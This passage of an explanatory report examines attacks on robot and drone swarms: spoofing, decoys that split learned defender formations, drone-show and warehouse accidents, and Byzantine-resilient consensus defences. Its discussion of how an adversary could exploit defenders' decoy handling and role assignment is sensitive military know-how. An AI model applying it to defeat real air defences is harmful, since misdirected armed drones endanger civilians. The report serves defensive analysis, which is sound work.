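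Shared maps can make a simple position error more harmful. Suppose a scout sees a vehicle 400 meters to its north, but spoofing has shifted the scout's reported position 300 meters east. The scout adds the 400 meters to its false position and enters the vehicle on the map 300 meters too far east. A teammate with a correct position would then fly to a point 300 meters east of the vehicle, whereas the scout, attacking alone under the same false signal, would still reach it because its own position and the target's would be wrong by the same amount.

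Spoofing a whole team could also break up its formation. A simple spoofer sends one set of signals, so receivers in different places compute nearly the same position. *Observations of Spoofing* describes this kind of interference around Smolensk, where aircraft appear to fly in circles, and over the Black Sea, where they appear to be approaching airports in Crimea. If drones used such positions to avoid collisions, even those hundreds of meters apart would seem about to collide, and the avoidance rule could scatter them.

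Letting drones vote on a target helps only if they make independent mistakes. Imagine five drones that each have a 20 percent chance of mistaking a decoy for a real target. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

or about 6 percent. But if all five run the same recognition network and look from a similar angle, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the vote may be wrong almost as often as a single drone. A decoy built to fool that network could win the vote nearly every time. If the five merely vote on images from one scout, the adversary has to deceive only the scout.

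Attackers could also exploit role assignment. When a group divides roles among its members, as the Ukrainian strike groups with Swarmer software do, a compromised member could in principle claim a role and not perform it, so that no other drone takes over. Phantom drones had a similar effect in the indoor exploration simulations.

Autonomy reduces exposure to jamming, which can affect every drone in an area and requires little knowledge of any of them. The remaining attacks are harder because the adversary has to know what the drones recognize and how they share it. Autonomy is therefore usually worthwhile for a drone that flies alone, but for a team it depends on whether the members check one another's reports with different sensors. Without such checks, a successful deception can affect more drones than the adversary could reach directly.

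### Decoys and split formations

Splitting an opponent's formation is valuable because a concentrated force can defeat the parts one at a time. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester put this into an equation in 1916. If both sides can fire repeatedly, have equally good weapons and can aim at any opponent, the larger force A that destroys a force B ends with

survivors = √(A² − B²)

Two forces of 60 would wipe each other out. But if one splits into two groups of 30 and the other fights each in turn, the concentrated force ends with √(60² − 30² − 30²), or about 42 survivors. The advantage of concentration is smaller for interceptors that destroy themselves when they hit, because each can remove at most one attacker. For them, a split matters mainly because those sent to the wrong place may not get back in time.

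In *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation*, Demir and Ure (2022) trained a neural network to decide when a defending swarm should split. A program summarized each swarm for the network as three clusters, each with a center and a spread, so the network did not track individual drones. Every second, the network chose how many groups to form, up to five, and how each group should move. A clustering program then assigned the drones to groups.

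The researchers showed three simulated engagements:

- In one, 100 defenders started close together and faced 50 attackers spread over a wide front. The defenders spread out, split into three groups and flew toward the centers of the attacking swarm.
- In another, 50 defenders faced 50 attackers in two waves. They formed three groups, two of which sped ahead to the second wave.
- The last used the same two waves but gave the network an extra reward for outnumbering attackers. The defenders stayed together against the first wave instead of splitting.

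The defenders eliminated every attacker in all three engagements. The difference between the last two shows that the reward used in training can determine whether a formation splits under the same attack. An adversary who knew or guessed that reward could choose an approach that drew the defenders apart.

Decoys might work against Demir and Ure's design, though they did not test this, because the network receives the positions of the opposing drones but no information about which ones are armed. Suppose 100 defenders face 50 armed drones, and the adversary adds two distant clusters of 50 decoys. If the defenders divide evenly among the three clusters, only about 33 will meet the armed drones, turning a two-to-one advantage into a disadvantage. The same problem could affect the herding method in which defenders split in proportion to the size of each attacking group.

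Movement alone can also act as a decoy. In the 2014 US Navy demonstration, one approaching vessel drew several guard boats away from their ship. The public accounts describe only one opponent, so they do not show whether the remaining boats could have stopped another.

In the war in Ukraine, decoys are a well-documented way to make human-directed air defenses waste ammunition and attention. Ignoring everything that looks like a decoy is unsafe because some carry explosives. The Gerbera that NATO shot down in September did, and according to Military Times, another found at a Lithuanian training ground in 2025 carried about 2 kilograms. If a defending team learned to ignore Gerberas, the adversary would have a reason to arm more of them.

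### Friendly and civilian objects mistaken for targets

A redirected drone can create an identification problem for everyone below it. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' center for unmanned systems, says in Reuters' *Latvia to strengthen anti-drone defences along its Russia and Belarus border* (2026) that his forces must identify an object before engaging it to avoid hitting a civilian airplane. According to the Latvian Ministry of Defence, NATO's patrols over Latvia may fire only after visual identification and only if they are certain that civilians are not in danger.

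These rules leave less time to act, and an adversary could exploit that by sending a drone along a civilian air route. They also do not prevent allies from destroying each other's drones. The drone that the Romanian F-16 shot down over Estonia was probably Ukrainian, but the pilot had good reason to fire because it was off course and possibly armed. Livingstone reports that spoofing has also sent Ukrainian interceptors into NATO airspace.

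The Rēzekne strike may have involved an error by the drones' own software. Kairišs suggests in European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026) that two drones hit the same point because their software searches for the kinds of targets it was programmed to find. The Latvian tanks look like tanks in Russia. If so, electronic warfare would have brought the drones to the wrong country, and image recognition would have picked out a target there.

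This would be an important example of autonomy's limits, because recognizing an oil tank does not establish which country it is in. A check against a reliable position could rule out the tank, but that check matters most when an adversary has falsified the drone's position. However, the explanation depends on both drones having hit the depot, and early reports attributed the fire to only one. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports that Latvian officials have no direct confirmation of why the two came down in nearly the same place.

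## Damage to people and property

The drones that strayed over the Baltic states carried explosives, but unarmed machines can also do harm. A disrupted team or fleet can cause damage in four ways. A falling or runaway machine can hit a person or an object. A damaged battery can catch fire and may ignite whatever is nearby. A misled guard team can leave people or property without its protection, allowing someone else to harm them. Finally, armed drones, or drones that find targets for other weapons, can cause an attack on the wrong place.

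Accidents are good evidence of the damage that impact and fire can do, because a drone of a given weight and speed hits equally hard whether a gust or an adversary brought it down. They are much weaker evidence of the damage from lost protection or misdirected force, which depends on what an opponent does next or what a weapon hits. No one has established that an attacker caused any of the accidents described here.

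### Sydney, May 2026

On the evening of May 25, 2026, about 1,000 drones took off for a light show over Cockle Bay, part of the Vivid Sydney festival. Shortly after the first image appeared, drones began to leave the formation, and 89 fell. Cove (2026), in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling*, reports that 83 landed in the water and six on the ground and nearby structures, including a bridge.

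The British operator, Skymagic, blames an unexpected change in the radio environment after takeoff. According to its statement in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, the change made some drones' positions less accurate, which triggered fail-safe landings. The pilots stopped the whole fleet in the air, assessed the problem, and ordered the unaffected drones to return. The fail-safe worked as intended, by the company's account, but it still put drones in the harbor and on walkways. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, point out that the closest landing site is not always the safest.

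Accounts differ on how safe the landings were. In *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions* (Clarke, 2026), a harbor worker says he heard drones smash onto the concrete marina from 20 meters away. In Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay*, he also says that the drones looked "well and truly outside their flying zones" and that one fell within meters of people he was with. A second worker said the drones nearly hit workers on the wharf. According to Man of Many's *RIP to the 89 Vivid Drones That Plunged Into Sydney Harbour*, Skymagic says that no drone crossed the safety boundary, and the festival says that, as far as it knows, none landed outside the exclusion zone.

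Both accounts could be partly right. Someone standing just outside the zone can be a few meters from a drone that lands just inside it, and some workers may have been inside the zone. A map of the zone and the drones' flight logs could resolve the disagreement, but neither appears to be public.

It is also unclear what changed the radio environment. Man of Many reports that Karen Jones, the head of the state tourism agency, ruled out deliberate interference. Skymagic's head of operations thought foul play unlikely but was "still investigating all possibilities", and by the end of the week the company referred to outside interference. That could mean a jammer or an ordinary transmitter that nobody had expected, so the case should be classed as an accident.

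The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) opened an investigation. Its case page, ATSB (2026), lists no injuries and gives the last quarter of 2026 as the expected completion date. The bureau does not appear to have published any findings yet.

The head of another drone-show company, quoted in GB News' *Onlookers run for cover as drones nosedive into Sydney Harbour*, put the loss at A$1,500 to A$2,400 per drone, or roughly A$130,000 to A$210,000 for all 89. The festival had planned 22 displays over 11 nights, but cancelled the remaining ones and put on fireworks instead. *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not* (Tomlin, 2026) mentions reports that about 100 of the drones carried pyrotechnics, which would have added a fire risk to the impacts. It is unclear whether any of these were among the 89.

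### Melbourne, Orlando and Hong Kong

The best-documented accident happened in Melbourne's Docklands on July 14, 2023, when 427 of 500 drones ended up in the harbor. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) traces it to wind. The manufacturer's wind limit for the drones was 8 meters per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 meters per second on the ground, and the pilot remarked that nobody had measured the wind at the height of the show. The wind at that height reached 18.5 meters per second.

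The drones flew about 1.5 meters apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another. As the wind pushed them off their paths, drones from the upper layers dropped into the lower layers. At one point, 397 drones were more than 0.8 meters from where they should have been. The pilot ordered the swarm to hold its position, but the motors could not hold it against the wind even at full power, and most of the drones sank into the water. The control screen had shown the wind speed in a corner throughout, but neither member of the flight crew knew it was there, and no alarm sounded.

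Investigators considered whether an adversary had caused the losses. They ruled out spoofing because the positions on the control screen matched security camera footage, which would not have happened if the drones had received false positions. Every command and change of flight mode they found came from the pilot or the drones' own programs. If an intruder had sent the drones elsewhere, the drones would probably not have reported being out of position, since they would have been where their instructions put them. If the operator keeps records like these, investigators can use them to tell an attack from an accident.

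The Orlando accident had a different cause and a much worse outcome. On December 21, 2024, drones collided above Lake Eola during a Sky Elements holiday show, and one flew into the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. His parents said he needed open-heart surgery (Fox News, 2025). In ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*, his mother says a blade cut his mouth and the drone left an imprint on his chest.

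The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes several errors at a drone show. The crew had not sent the drones the file with their final flight paths, and the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees, which put the safety fence too close to the audience. The crew had also set the fence to 5 meters instead of the company's standard 1 meter. After the collisions, the pilot judged it safer to let the remaining drones finish the show than to interrupt it. These findings are preliminary. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, later suspended a pilot's license over multiple safety violations at the show.

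In Hong Kong, 46 drones fell into the harbor during a festival in October 2018. The Hong Kong Tourism Board, which organized the event, attributed this to jamming of the drones' satellite signals and put the loss at about one million Hong Kong dollars. This accident most resembles an attack, but the evidence is much weaker than for Melbourne because no published investigation appears to confirm the jamming or identify who was responsible.

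| Show | Drones lost | Reported cause | Source of the explanation | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2018 | 46 | Jammed satellite signals | Organizers | None reported |
| Melbourne, 2023 | 427 of 500 | Wind at more than twice the limit | ATSB, final report | None reported |
| Orlando, 2024 | About 48 of 498 | Missing flight-path file and misaligned show | NTSB, preliminary report | One child, serious |
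| Sydney, 2026 | 89 of about 1,000 | Change in the radio environment | Operator | None |

The Orlando figure adds up the drones that the operator and the police recovered and those that probably sank in the lake.

### How hard a falling drone hits

A simple illustration gives an idea of the forces involved. A falling drone speeds up until air resistance equals its weight, and from then on it falls at a constant speed v:

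v = √(2mg / (ρD))

Here m is the drone's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 meters per second squared), and ρ is the density of air, about 1.225 kilograms per cubic meter. D is the drag area, which combines the drone's size with how poorly its shape slips through the air. For a drone of 1 kilogram with a drag area of 0.05 square meters,

v = √(2 × 1 × 9.81 / (1.225 × 0.05)) ≈ 18 meters per second

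energy = ½mv² ≈ 160 joules

American rules for routine flight over people allow far less. For drones over 0.55 pounds that may fly over people without an airworthiness certificate, the stricter limit is the injury caused by a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy. A looser limit of 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) applies to drones that may not fly over outdoor gatherings. The illustrative drone carries almost eleven times the stricter limit and nearly five times the looser one.

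These figures are not directly comparable, because the limits apply to the energy transferred to the person, and a real drone transfers only part of its energy, since it may bend, break or glance off. Still, the drone in the example would exceed the stricter limit if it transferred just a tenth of its energy. The rules also forbid exposed blades that could cut skin, an injury the energy calculation does not cover. Drone shows usually fly under separate permission and keep away from spectators, so the limits serve here only as a measure of danger.

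Combining the two formulas gives an energy of m²g / (ρD), so doubling the mass without changing the drag area quadruples the energy. The Melbourne drones weighed 725 grams, and with the same drag area they would have landed with about 84 joules. The Orlando drones weighed 2.18 pounds, almost exactly the kilogram in the illustration. However, the one that hit the boy was flying toward the audience, not just dropping, so its speed and energy may have been quite different.

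The 1-kilogram drone reaches 15 joules of kinetic energy after falling less than 2 meters, about 73 after 10 meters and 153 after 50. Lowering a show from 120 meters to 50 would barely soften the impact, but it would shorten the fall from about 8 seconds to 4, so the wind would have half as long to carry the drone toward the audience.

### Why distance matters most

The number of people that falling drones can be expected to hit is

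expected strikes = falling drones × impact area × crowd density

The impact area is the area around a person where the center of a falling drone must land to hit them. If a person takes up a circle with a radius of 25 centimeters and a drone one of 20 centimeters, the impact area is π × 0.45², or about 0.64 square meters. If 90 drones fall at random over an audience with one person per square meter, the expected number of strikes is 90 × 0.64 × 1, or about 58. The expected number is slightly more than one over a promenade with one person per 50 square meters, and zero over water closed to people.

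Operators have very different degrees of control over the three factors in the formula. They cannot know in advance how many drones will fail. The impact area has a minimum set by the size of a human body, and it grows when drones fall at an angle, because a standing person then blocks more of their path. In a wind of 16 meters per second, the drone in the example would fall at about 42 degrees from the vertical, which would roughly triple the impact area for a person 1.7 meters tall. Crowd density is the only factor that operators can reduce to zero, by keeping people out of the area where drones could fall.

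The accidents fit this pattern. About nine times as many drones fell in Melbourne as in Orlando, but the Melbourne drones fell mostly over a harbor that the authorities had closed to boats. In Orlando, a single drone reached the crowd and injured the boy.

The Melbourne show flew over water, but the pilot left only 47 to 54 meters between the flight area and a jetty open to the public. The operator's own rules required at least 70 meters. The ATSB calculated that drones flying at full speed with a tailwind of 16 meters per second would have needed more than 100 meters. To clear a boat's mast, the pilot had also raised the show's planned height to 126 meters, above the permitted 120. The ATSB could not establish whether any drone left the exclusion zone.

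The illustrative drone takes about 8 seconds to fall 120 meters. A wind of 8 meters per second could carry it up to 64 meters as it falls, and a wind of 16 meters per second could carry it up to 128 meters. An exclusion zone that is adequate at the drones' wind limit can therefore be much too small when the wind exceeds that limit, which is also when drones are most likely to fall.

Small errors on the ground can use up the same margin. A 7-degree rotation like the one in Orlando moves a point by about 12 meters if it is 100 meters from the center of rotation. The error also moves any fence that exists only in the drones' software, but not a physical barrier that keeps spectators back.

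### Battery fires

A drone's battery can do more damage than its fall. Each Melbourne drone carried up to 42.56 watt-hours of energy, or about 153,000 joules, roughly 1,800 times the impact energy calculated above. The motors normally draw this energy slowly. But a crash can damage the thin separator inside a lithium-ion cell, and the cell may then heat itself faster than the heat can escape. This process, called thermal runaway, can start a fire where the drone lands, even if it hits no one.

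This seems to have happened when a New York police drone fell near the World Cup fan zone in Brooklyn Bridge Park in June 2026. Brooklyn Eagle reports that officers were flying it when it malfunctioned and dropped to the pavement, where its battery began to burn. Firefighters sent an engine, a ladder truck and a hazardous-materials unit, and closed the incident after about 45 minutes. The fire did not spread, nobody was hurt, and the fan zone stayed open.

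The cause remains undetermined. The police call it a malfunction, but the manufacturer, Skydio, told Brooklyn Eagle that the available flight logs showed no sign of a safety malfunction that could explain it. The logs may be incomplete, and a fault may leave no trace in them, so Skydio's statement is not evidence of an attack.

Another of the department's Skydio X10 drones had caught fire on May 12, 2025, after landing on the roof of a Brooklyn police station. Officers or firefighters put the fire out with an extinguisher before it damaged the building. Skydio's chief executive traced it to a worn battery connector. DroneXL (2025) reports that this was the first known case of the failure in a customer's drone, after hundreds of thousands of flights. Skydio then began checking the data its drones send back for early signs of wear. sUAS News treats the second fire as evidence against that safeguard,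 but the cause of that fire is unknown, so the connector may or may not have been involved.

A fire has far more to burn when robots are packed closely in a building. The British online grocer Ocado has had two major warehouse fires. In February 2019, a fault in a battery charging unit set a robot alight in Andover, according to Retail Insight Network, and the fire destroyed the warehouse. The site had handled more than 30,000 orders, about a tenth of Ocado's capacity.

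The other fire started on July 16, 2021, when three robots collided on the storage grid in Erith, in southeast London. The sprinklers came on. About 800 people evacuated the building, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*. Bateman (2021) reports in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* that the fire brigade sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters. Nobody was injured.

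The Erith fire shows that interrupting a large automated warehouse can be very expensive even when the physical damage is small. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) puts the damage at less than 1 percent of the grid and credits fire protection measures, many of which the company had added after a 2019 safety review. The warehouse was operating again two days later, but Davey (2021) reports that the fire cost Ocado Retail about 35 million pounds in revenue, because the site normally processed up to 150,000 orders a week.

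The comparison between Andover and Erith is encouraging but does not prove that the new measures caused the difference in outcome. The fires had different causes, and one may have started where it could spread more easily. At Erith, a collision between only three robots started a serious fire, so a fault or an attack in the traffic software would not have to affect many machines to cause another.

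### Lost protection and misdirected force

A guard team may fail without any visible sign. Its drones can stay in the air with full batteries and still leave a gap like those in the encirclement simulations. The damage then depends on whether anyone gets through the gap and what they do once inside.

Accidents and attacks differ most in whether an intruder knows when a security gap will open. If a random fault leaves a gate unwatched for 10 minutes a day, an intruder who is unaware of it and arrives at a random time has a 10 in 1,440, or 0.7 percent, chance of finding the gate unwatched, while one who caused the gap can arrive during it. A fault record that looks harmless in ordinary operation is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an adversary.

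A site can also lose protection when its operator grounds the guard drones as a precaution. Vivid Sydney grounded its whole drone program for almost three weeks after fewer than a tenth of the drones fell. A site that grounded its guard drones for that long would need people or cameras to take over, and an adversary could try to cause such a grounding with a small disruption. No public case appears to show this happening to a robot guard team.

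Misdirected force is potentially the most destructive of the four routes, because most of the energy comes from a weapon rather than from the drone's fall. Two kilograms of TNT release about 8.4 million joules, more than 50,000 times the impact energy of the 1-kilogram drone. The military cases include an oil depot hit by stray drones, and a similar error over a crowded place could kill many people. An unarmed surveillance drone can do comparable harm if someone fires at the position it reports.

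The expected-strikes formula is of little use for either route. It assumes that drones fall at random, but a weapon with automatic target recognition searches for targets, and an intruder looks for what the guards were protecting.

### What an adversary could make worse

An adversary could make more drones fall by disrupting something they all depend on. In Melbourne, wind disturbed the air they were flying in, and the fleet lost 85 percent of its drones. A jammer could in principle affect a similar share if the drones had no other way to determine their positions. How many fell would depend on their fail-safe. In Sydney, more than 900 drones stayed up or returned despite the disturbance.

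A false position is more dangerous than a missing one because it could move drones toward people without triggering a landing. A software fence compares the drone's estimated position with a stored boundary. If spoofing shifts the estimate by 50 meters, the drone can fly 50 meters past the fence before the software reacts. A physical exclusion zone still helps because the drone has to cross it to reach people. But operators size these zones for a drone that loses power and falls, so they may not contain one that keeps flying under an adversary's control.

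Some safeguards do not depend on the drones' software, radio links or satellite signals. During a spoofing attack, a barrier still keeps spectators back, a lighter drone still hits with less force, and propeller guards still protect skin. If two robots collide and start a fire, sprinklers respond to the heat regardless of what caused the collision. The table sorts the main safeguards by whether an adversary who disrupted the fleet could also weaken them. The sorting is based on how the safeguards work, since none of them was tested against an attack in the accidents.

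| Route to harm | How an adversary could make it worse | Safeguards that would still work | Safeguards that might fail as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Bring down more drones, or move them toward people | Distance from the crowd, closed water, low weight, propeller guards | Software fences, return to base, remote motor shutoff |
| Fire | Cause collisions, or suppress warnings about batteries | Sprinklers, fire barriers, evacuation | Battery monitoring over a network |
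| Lost protection | Open a gap at a chosen time, or force a grounding | Walls, locks, human guards and separate cameras | Patrols run by the same software |
| Misdirected force | Falsify the drone's position or the target's | Approval by someone who can check the location independently | Approval based only on the drone's own report |

In Melbourne, the copilot used remote motor shutoff to bring down a drone that had flown away, which was safer than letting it continue over the city. The same function would be dangerous in an adversary's hands, because it could make every drone within reach of the command fall. It also needs a working radio link, so a jammer could block it when the pilot needed it. Neither misuse nor jamming is likely to injure anyone if people are far enough away.

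## Detecting, containing and limiting an attack

Barriers, sprinklers and low weight limit the harm once a team has gone wrong, but defenders can also act earlier. Before deployment, they can search a mission for weaknesses with tools such as SwarmFuzz or train a learned team against adversaries. During operation, the robots can filter the values they receive, exclude members that send false data and contain a hijacked machine. If their position data or radio link becomes unreliable, they switch to a fail-safe.

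### Discarding extreme values

Plain averaging fails because a robot gives weight to every value it receives, however implausible. The standard fix is the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. The designer chooses a number F, the maximum number of neighbors sending false values that a robot should be able to tolerate. In each round, the robot discards the F highest of the values above its own and the F lowest of those below. If there are fewer than F values on one side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the rest with its own value. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) notes that an older version of the algorithm removed the F highest and F lowest values regardless of how they compared with the robot's own.

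Suppose a robot has the value 10, its neighbors report 9, 10.5, 11 and 50, and F is 1. The robot discards 50 from above and 9 from below:

W-MSR: (10 + 10.5 + 11) / 3 = 10.5

plain average: (10 + 9 + 10.5 + 11 + 50) / 5 = 18.1

The robot discarded the false 50 without having to know who was lying, but it also discarded an honest 9. A subtler liar could report 10.8. The robot would then discard the honest 11 and keep the false value, but the result would be 10.4, which does little damage. A false value above the robot's own survives only if the robot has discarded F values at least as high. If there are no more than F liars nearby, at least one of those discarded values came from an honest neighbor, so the surviving false value is no higher than an honest one. The same reasoning applies to values below the robot's own, so every surviving value lies within the range of the honest ones. Liars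 can still influence where in that range the team ends up, so the value the robots agree on may not be the true average.

The rule also works for the three robots whose headings were 0, 30 and 90 degrees. Under plain averaging, C held 90 degrees and pulled A and B to that heading. With F = 1, A discards C's heading and averages its own with B's, moving to 15 degrees, then 22.5, and gradually approaching 30. B has one neighbor with a lower heading and one with a higher heading, so it discards both and stays at 30. A and B therefore converge on an honest heading.

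This works only if C tells both robots the same thing. If C reports −10 degrees to A and 90 to B, A and B each have one value on either side of their own and discard both. A stays at 0 and B at 30, and they never agree.

F is also hard to choose. If two neighbors report 50 in the first example and F is still 1, one lie survives and the result is 20.4. But a high F can suppress accurate reports. If only one scout sees a target move, its neighbors discard its report as an outlier. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* that F + 1 honest robots must independently observe a change before the team's shared value can reflect it.

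### Why sparse teams cannot rely on the filter

The robots reach agreement only if enough information gets past the filter. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) expresses this requirement through a property called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with at least r neighbors outside that group. W-MSR guarantees agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest robot has more than F lying neighbors.

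Every robot then needs at least 2F + 1 neighbors to tolerate F liars, which means three for one liar and 11 for five. Even if every robot can hear every other, the team needs at least five robots to meet the condition for one liar and 21 for five.

A ring in which each robot receives headings only from its two nearest neighbors can fail to agree even when no robot sends false headings. Suppose three adjacent robots in a ring of six hold a heading of 0 degrees and the other three hold 90. A robot at the border between the groups has one neighbor with its own heading and one with the other heading. With F = 1, it discards the heading that differs, so both groups keep their headings forever. Encirclement rules that use only two neighbors therefore need more links to get this protection.

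Adding links helps only if they are in the right places. Zhang and colleagues describe a network of two halves, in which every robot is linked to all the others in its own half but to only one in the other. In a team of 20, each robot would have ten neighbors. If the halves start with different values, every robot discards the only outside value it receives, and the team never agrees. Two groups of drones on either side of a building could end up with links like these. Wardega and colleagues state the requirement as ordinary connectivity, the number of robots an adversary would have to remove to split the network, but this example has high connectivity and still fails.

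Such traps are less common in networks with random links. Zhang and colleagues show that in a standard random model, robustness appears at the same density of links as ordinary connectivity. They also prove that checking whether a particular network is robust is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. A team that moves would have to repeat the check as its links change.

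The rule requires this condition partly because it uses only local information. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that some networks with a robustness of only 2F fail. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) reports that a different condition, (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness, is necessary and sufficient when the whole team has at most F liars and each tells all its neighbors the same thing. The three robots in the example meet this second condition, which is why A and B could agree until C began telling them different things.

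Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, design networks that reach maximum robustness with the fewest communication links, because dense communication is a problem for robots with limited range and energy. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, reduce the number of direct links a team needs by letting robots relay values from beyond their immediate neighbors, but values from different distances may arrive at different times.

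Robots can also give up exact agreement. In the method from *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022), each robot always gives some weight to its own starting value. This limits the error on any network, including those with three neighbors per robot, where W-MSR has no useful guarantee according to the paper. If A and B in the example gave half the weight to their starting headings, they would settle at about 26 and 41 degrees instead of following C all the way to 90.

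### Accusations and blocklists

A filter leaves lying robots in the team, so they can try again every round. Wardega and colleagues propose that robots accuse one another and block those that are probably lying. Every robot signs its messages with a key from a trusted authority, so an adversary cannot invent extra members. A robot that catches another in a contradiction broadcasts a signed accusation, and honest robots pass it on.

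When the team is tracking a target, a robot makes an accusation if

- a report arrived from farther away than the radio network could have carried it in the time,
- the robot should have seen the reported target itself but did not,
- it can see the target in a place the target could not have reached from the reported position, or
- two reports from the same observer imply an impossible speed.

An accusation alone does not show who is lying, because a liar can accuse an honest robot. But if honest robots never make false accusations, at least one of the accuser and the accused must be a liar. Each robot finds the largest set of accusations in which no robot appears twice, and blocks both robots in every pair. Since each pair contains at least one liar, the team never blocks more honest robots than liars.

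The paper illustrates this with seven robots, two of which, 1 and 6, report false targets. Honest robots 0 and 5 travel to the false positions, find nothing and make accusations. Robot 3 sees the real target and accuses both 1 and 6. The team pairs robot 3 with 6 and robot 0 with 1, then ignores target reports from all four, including robot 3, the only robot that could see the target. Robots 0 and 3 still move with the team and forward messages.

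In a larger simulation, 200 honest robots and 100 liars tracked a moving target. The honest robots blocked all the liars by about step 200 or 400 (the paper gives both figures) and then tracked the target with almost no error. Each liar was blocked as a pair with an honest robot, so 100 honest robots also lost their influence. W-MSR did worse in the same test. With F = 100, the liars could not mislead the team, but information about the target could not spread either. With F = 15, some robots followed the target, but the liars never lost their influence.

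This method also works for tasks other than averaging. In another simulation, 40 honest robots estimated their positions using 80 other honest robots as fixed reference points, while 50 liars sent false reference positions. Errors reached about 20 meters at first but returned to normal after the team blocked the liars. A guard team might not have that much time, because an intruder needs only a brief gap.

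The weakest assumption is that honest robots never accuse anyone by mistake. A robot might miss a target behind a wall and accuse the honest teammate that reported it. Someone who spoofed an honest robot's satellite receiver could cause the same error on purpose, since the robot would look for the target in the wrong place. Two honest robots could then block each other even though the adversary had compromised no member of the team. Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations to future work, and their evidence comes only from simulation.

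### Making false reports costly

*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) tested a different kind of exclusion on real robots. A blockchain is a record that every participant keeps a copy of, so no single member can quietly change it. The robots estimated what fraction of the floor tiles was white and sent their estimates to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The system rewarded robots for useful information and penalized harmful robots until they could no longer take part.

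*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), the researchers' own summary on Robohub, reports that both real and simulated swarms neutralized harmful robots without human help. This shows that exclusion can work on hardware, but the task, counting floor tiles, is an easy case because the floor does not change and any robot can inspect it again. Robots guarding a site may get only one look at an intruder.

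Scarce tokens also make it harder for one robot to pose as many. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, a 2020 forerunner of the experiments, explains that a robot can send only as many transactions as its tokens allow. The blockchain record can help investigators find irregularities afterward. However, robots have less computing power than internet servers and may be out of contact for longer. Rocking Robots, a trade site, reports that the 2023 system needed more processing, memory and storage, but that the researchers considered the extra load manageable. A delay of several seconds, which hardly matters for counting tiles, could be too long for avoiding a collision.

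### When honest drones repeat the lie

Most methods of exclusion assume that the honest majority stays honest. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this assumption might fail. In its model, each drone answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a target is present, and sends its answer to a ground station. The drones also tend to copy neighbors whose reports agree with other reports. An honest drone surrounded by drones that send false reports may therefore begin to report the opposite of what it sees, and its neighbors may then copy it.

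The share p of honest drones that the others have misled settles where

p = 2ε(1 − ε) + (1 − 2ε)² × (p + βP) / (1 + β)

Here ε is the chance of an honest sensor error, β is the number of malicious drones per honest one, and P is the probability that a malicious drone reverses its report. The last fraction is the share of a drone's neighbors that reverse theirs. With a sensor error of 10 percent, one malicious drone for every two honest ones and a reversal probability of 80 percent, this becomes

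p = 0.18 + 0.64 × (p + 0.4) / 1.5

so p is about 0.61. In the simulation of 500 drones, each with ten neighbors, it settled at about 58 percent. Misled honest drones and malicious ones together would make about 64 percent of all reports wrong.

Within about two rounds, more than half of the drones had been misled, and the usual defenses then failed. The table shows how often the ground station reached the right answer when there was one malicious drone for every two honest ones.

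| Method | Liars reverse 30% of reports | Liars reverse 80% of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Over 99% | 0.13% |
| Reputation weighting | 99.99% | 0.16% |
| Reputation based on a beta distribution | 100% | 0.21% |
| Ren and colleagues' method | 99.99% | 99.95% |

Majority voting did much worse than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time, because the majority was consistently wrong. The reputation methods failed because they scored each drone by its agreement with the group's decision, so they rewarded drones that sent false reports and penalized those that still reported truthfully. The token system could have the same problem if its contract measured usefulness by agreement with the group.

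Ren and colleagues' defense has the ground station predict how many honest drones the malicious ones have misled and allow for this when it reads the reports. It does not try to identify the malicious drones. If the station expects 64 percent of the reports to be wrong, it treats a clear majority for "no target" as evidence that there is a target.

The ground station must know roughly how many malicious drones there are and how often they lie. Accuracy stayed above 99 percent when its estimates were off by up to 20 percent. But an error that size in a reversal probability of 80 percent leaves the estimate between 64 and 96 percent, which is still above the 50 percent beyond which the majority is misled. If the malicious drones suddenly lowered their reversal probability to 30 percent, most reports would become correct again, and a station that had not noticed would reverse a correct majority.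 A companion article, *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), lists adversaries that change tactics as an open problem.

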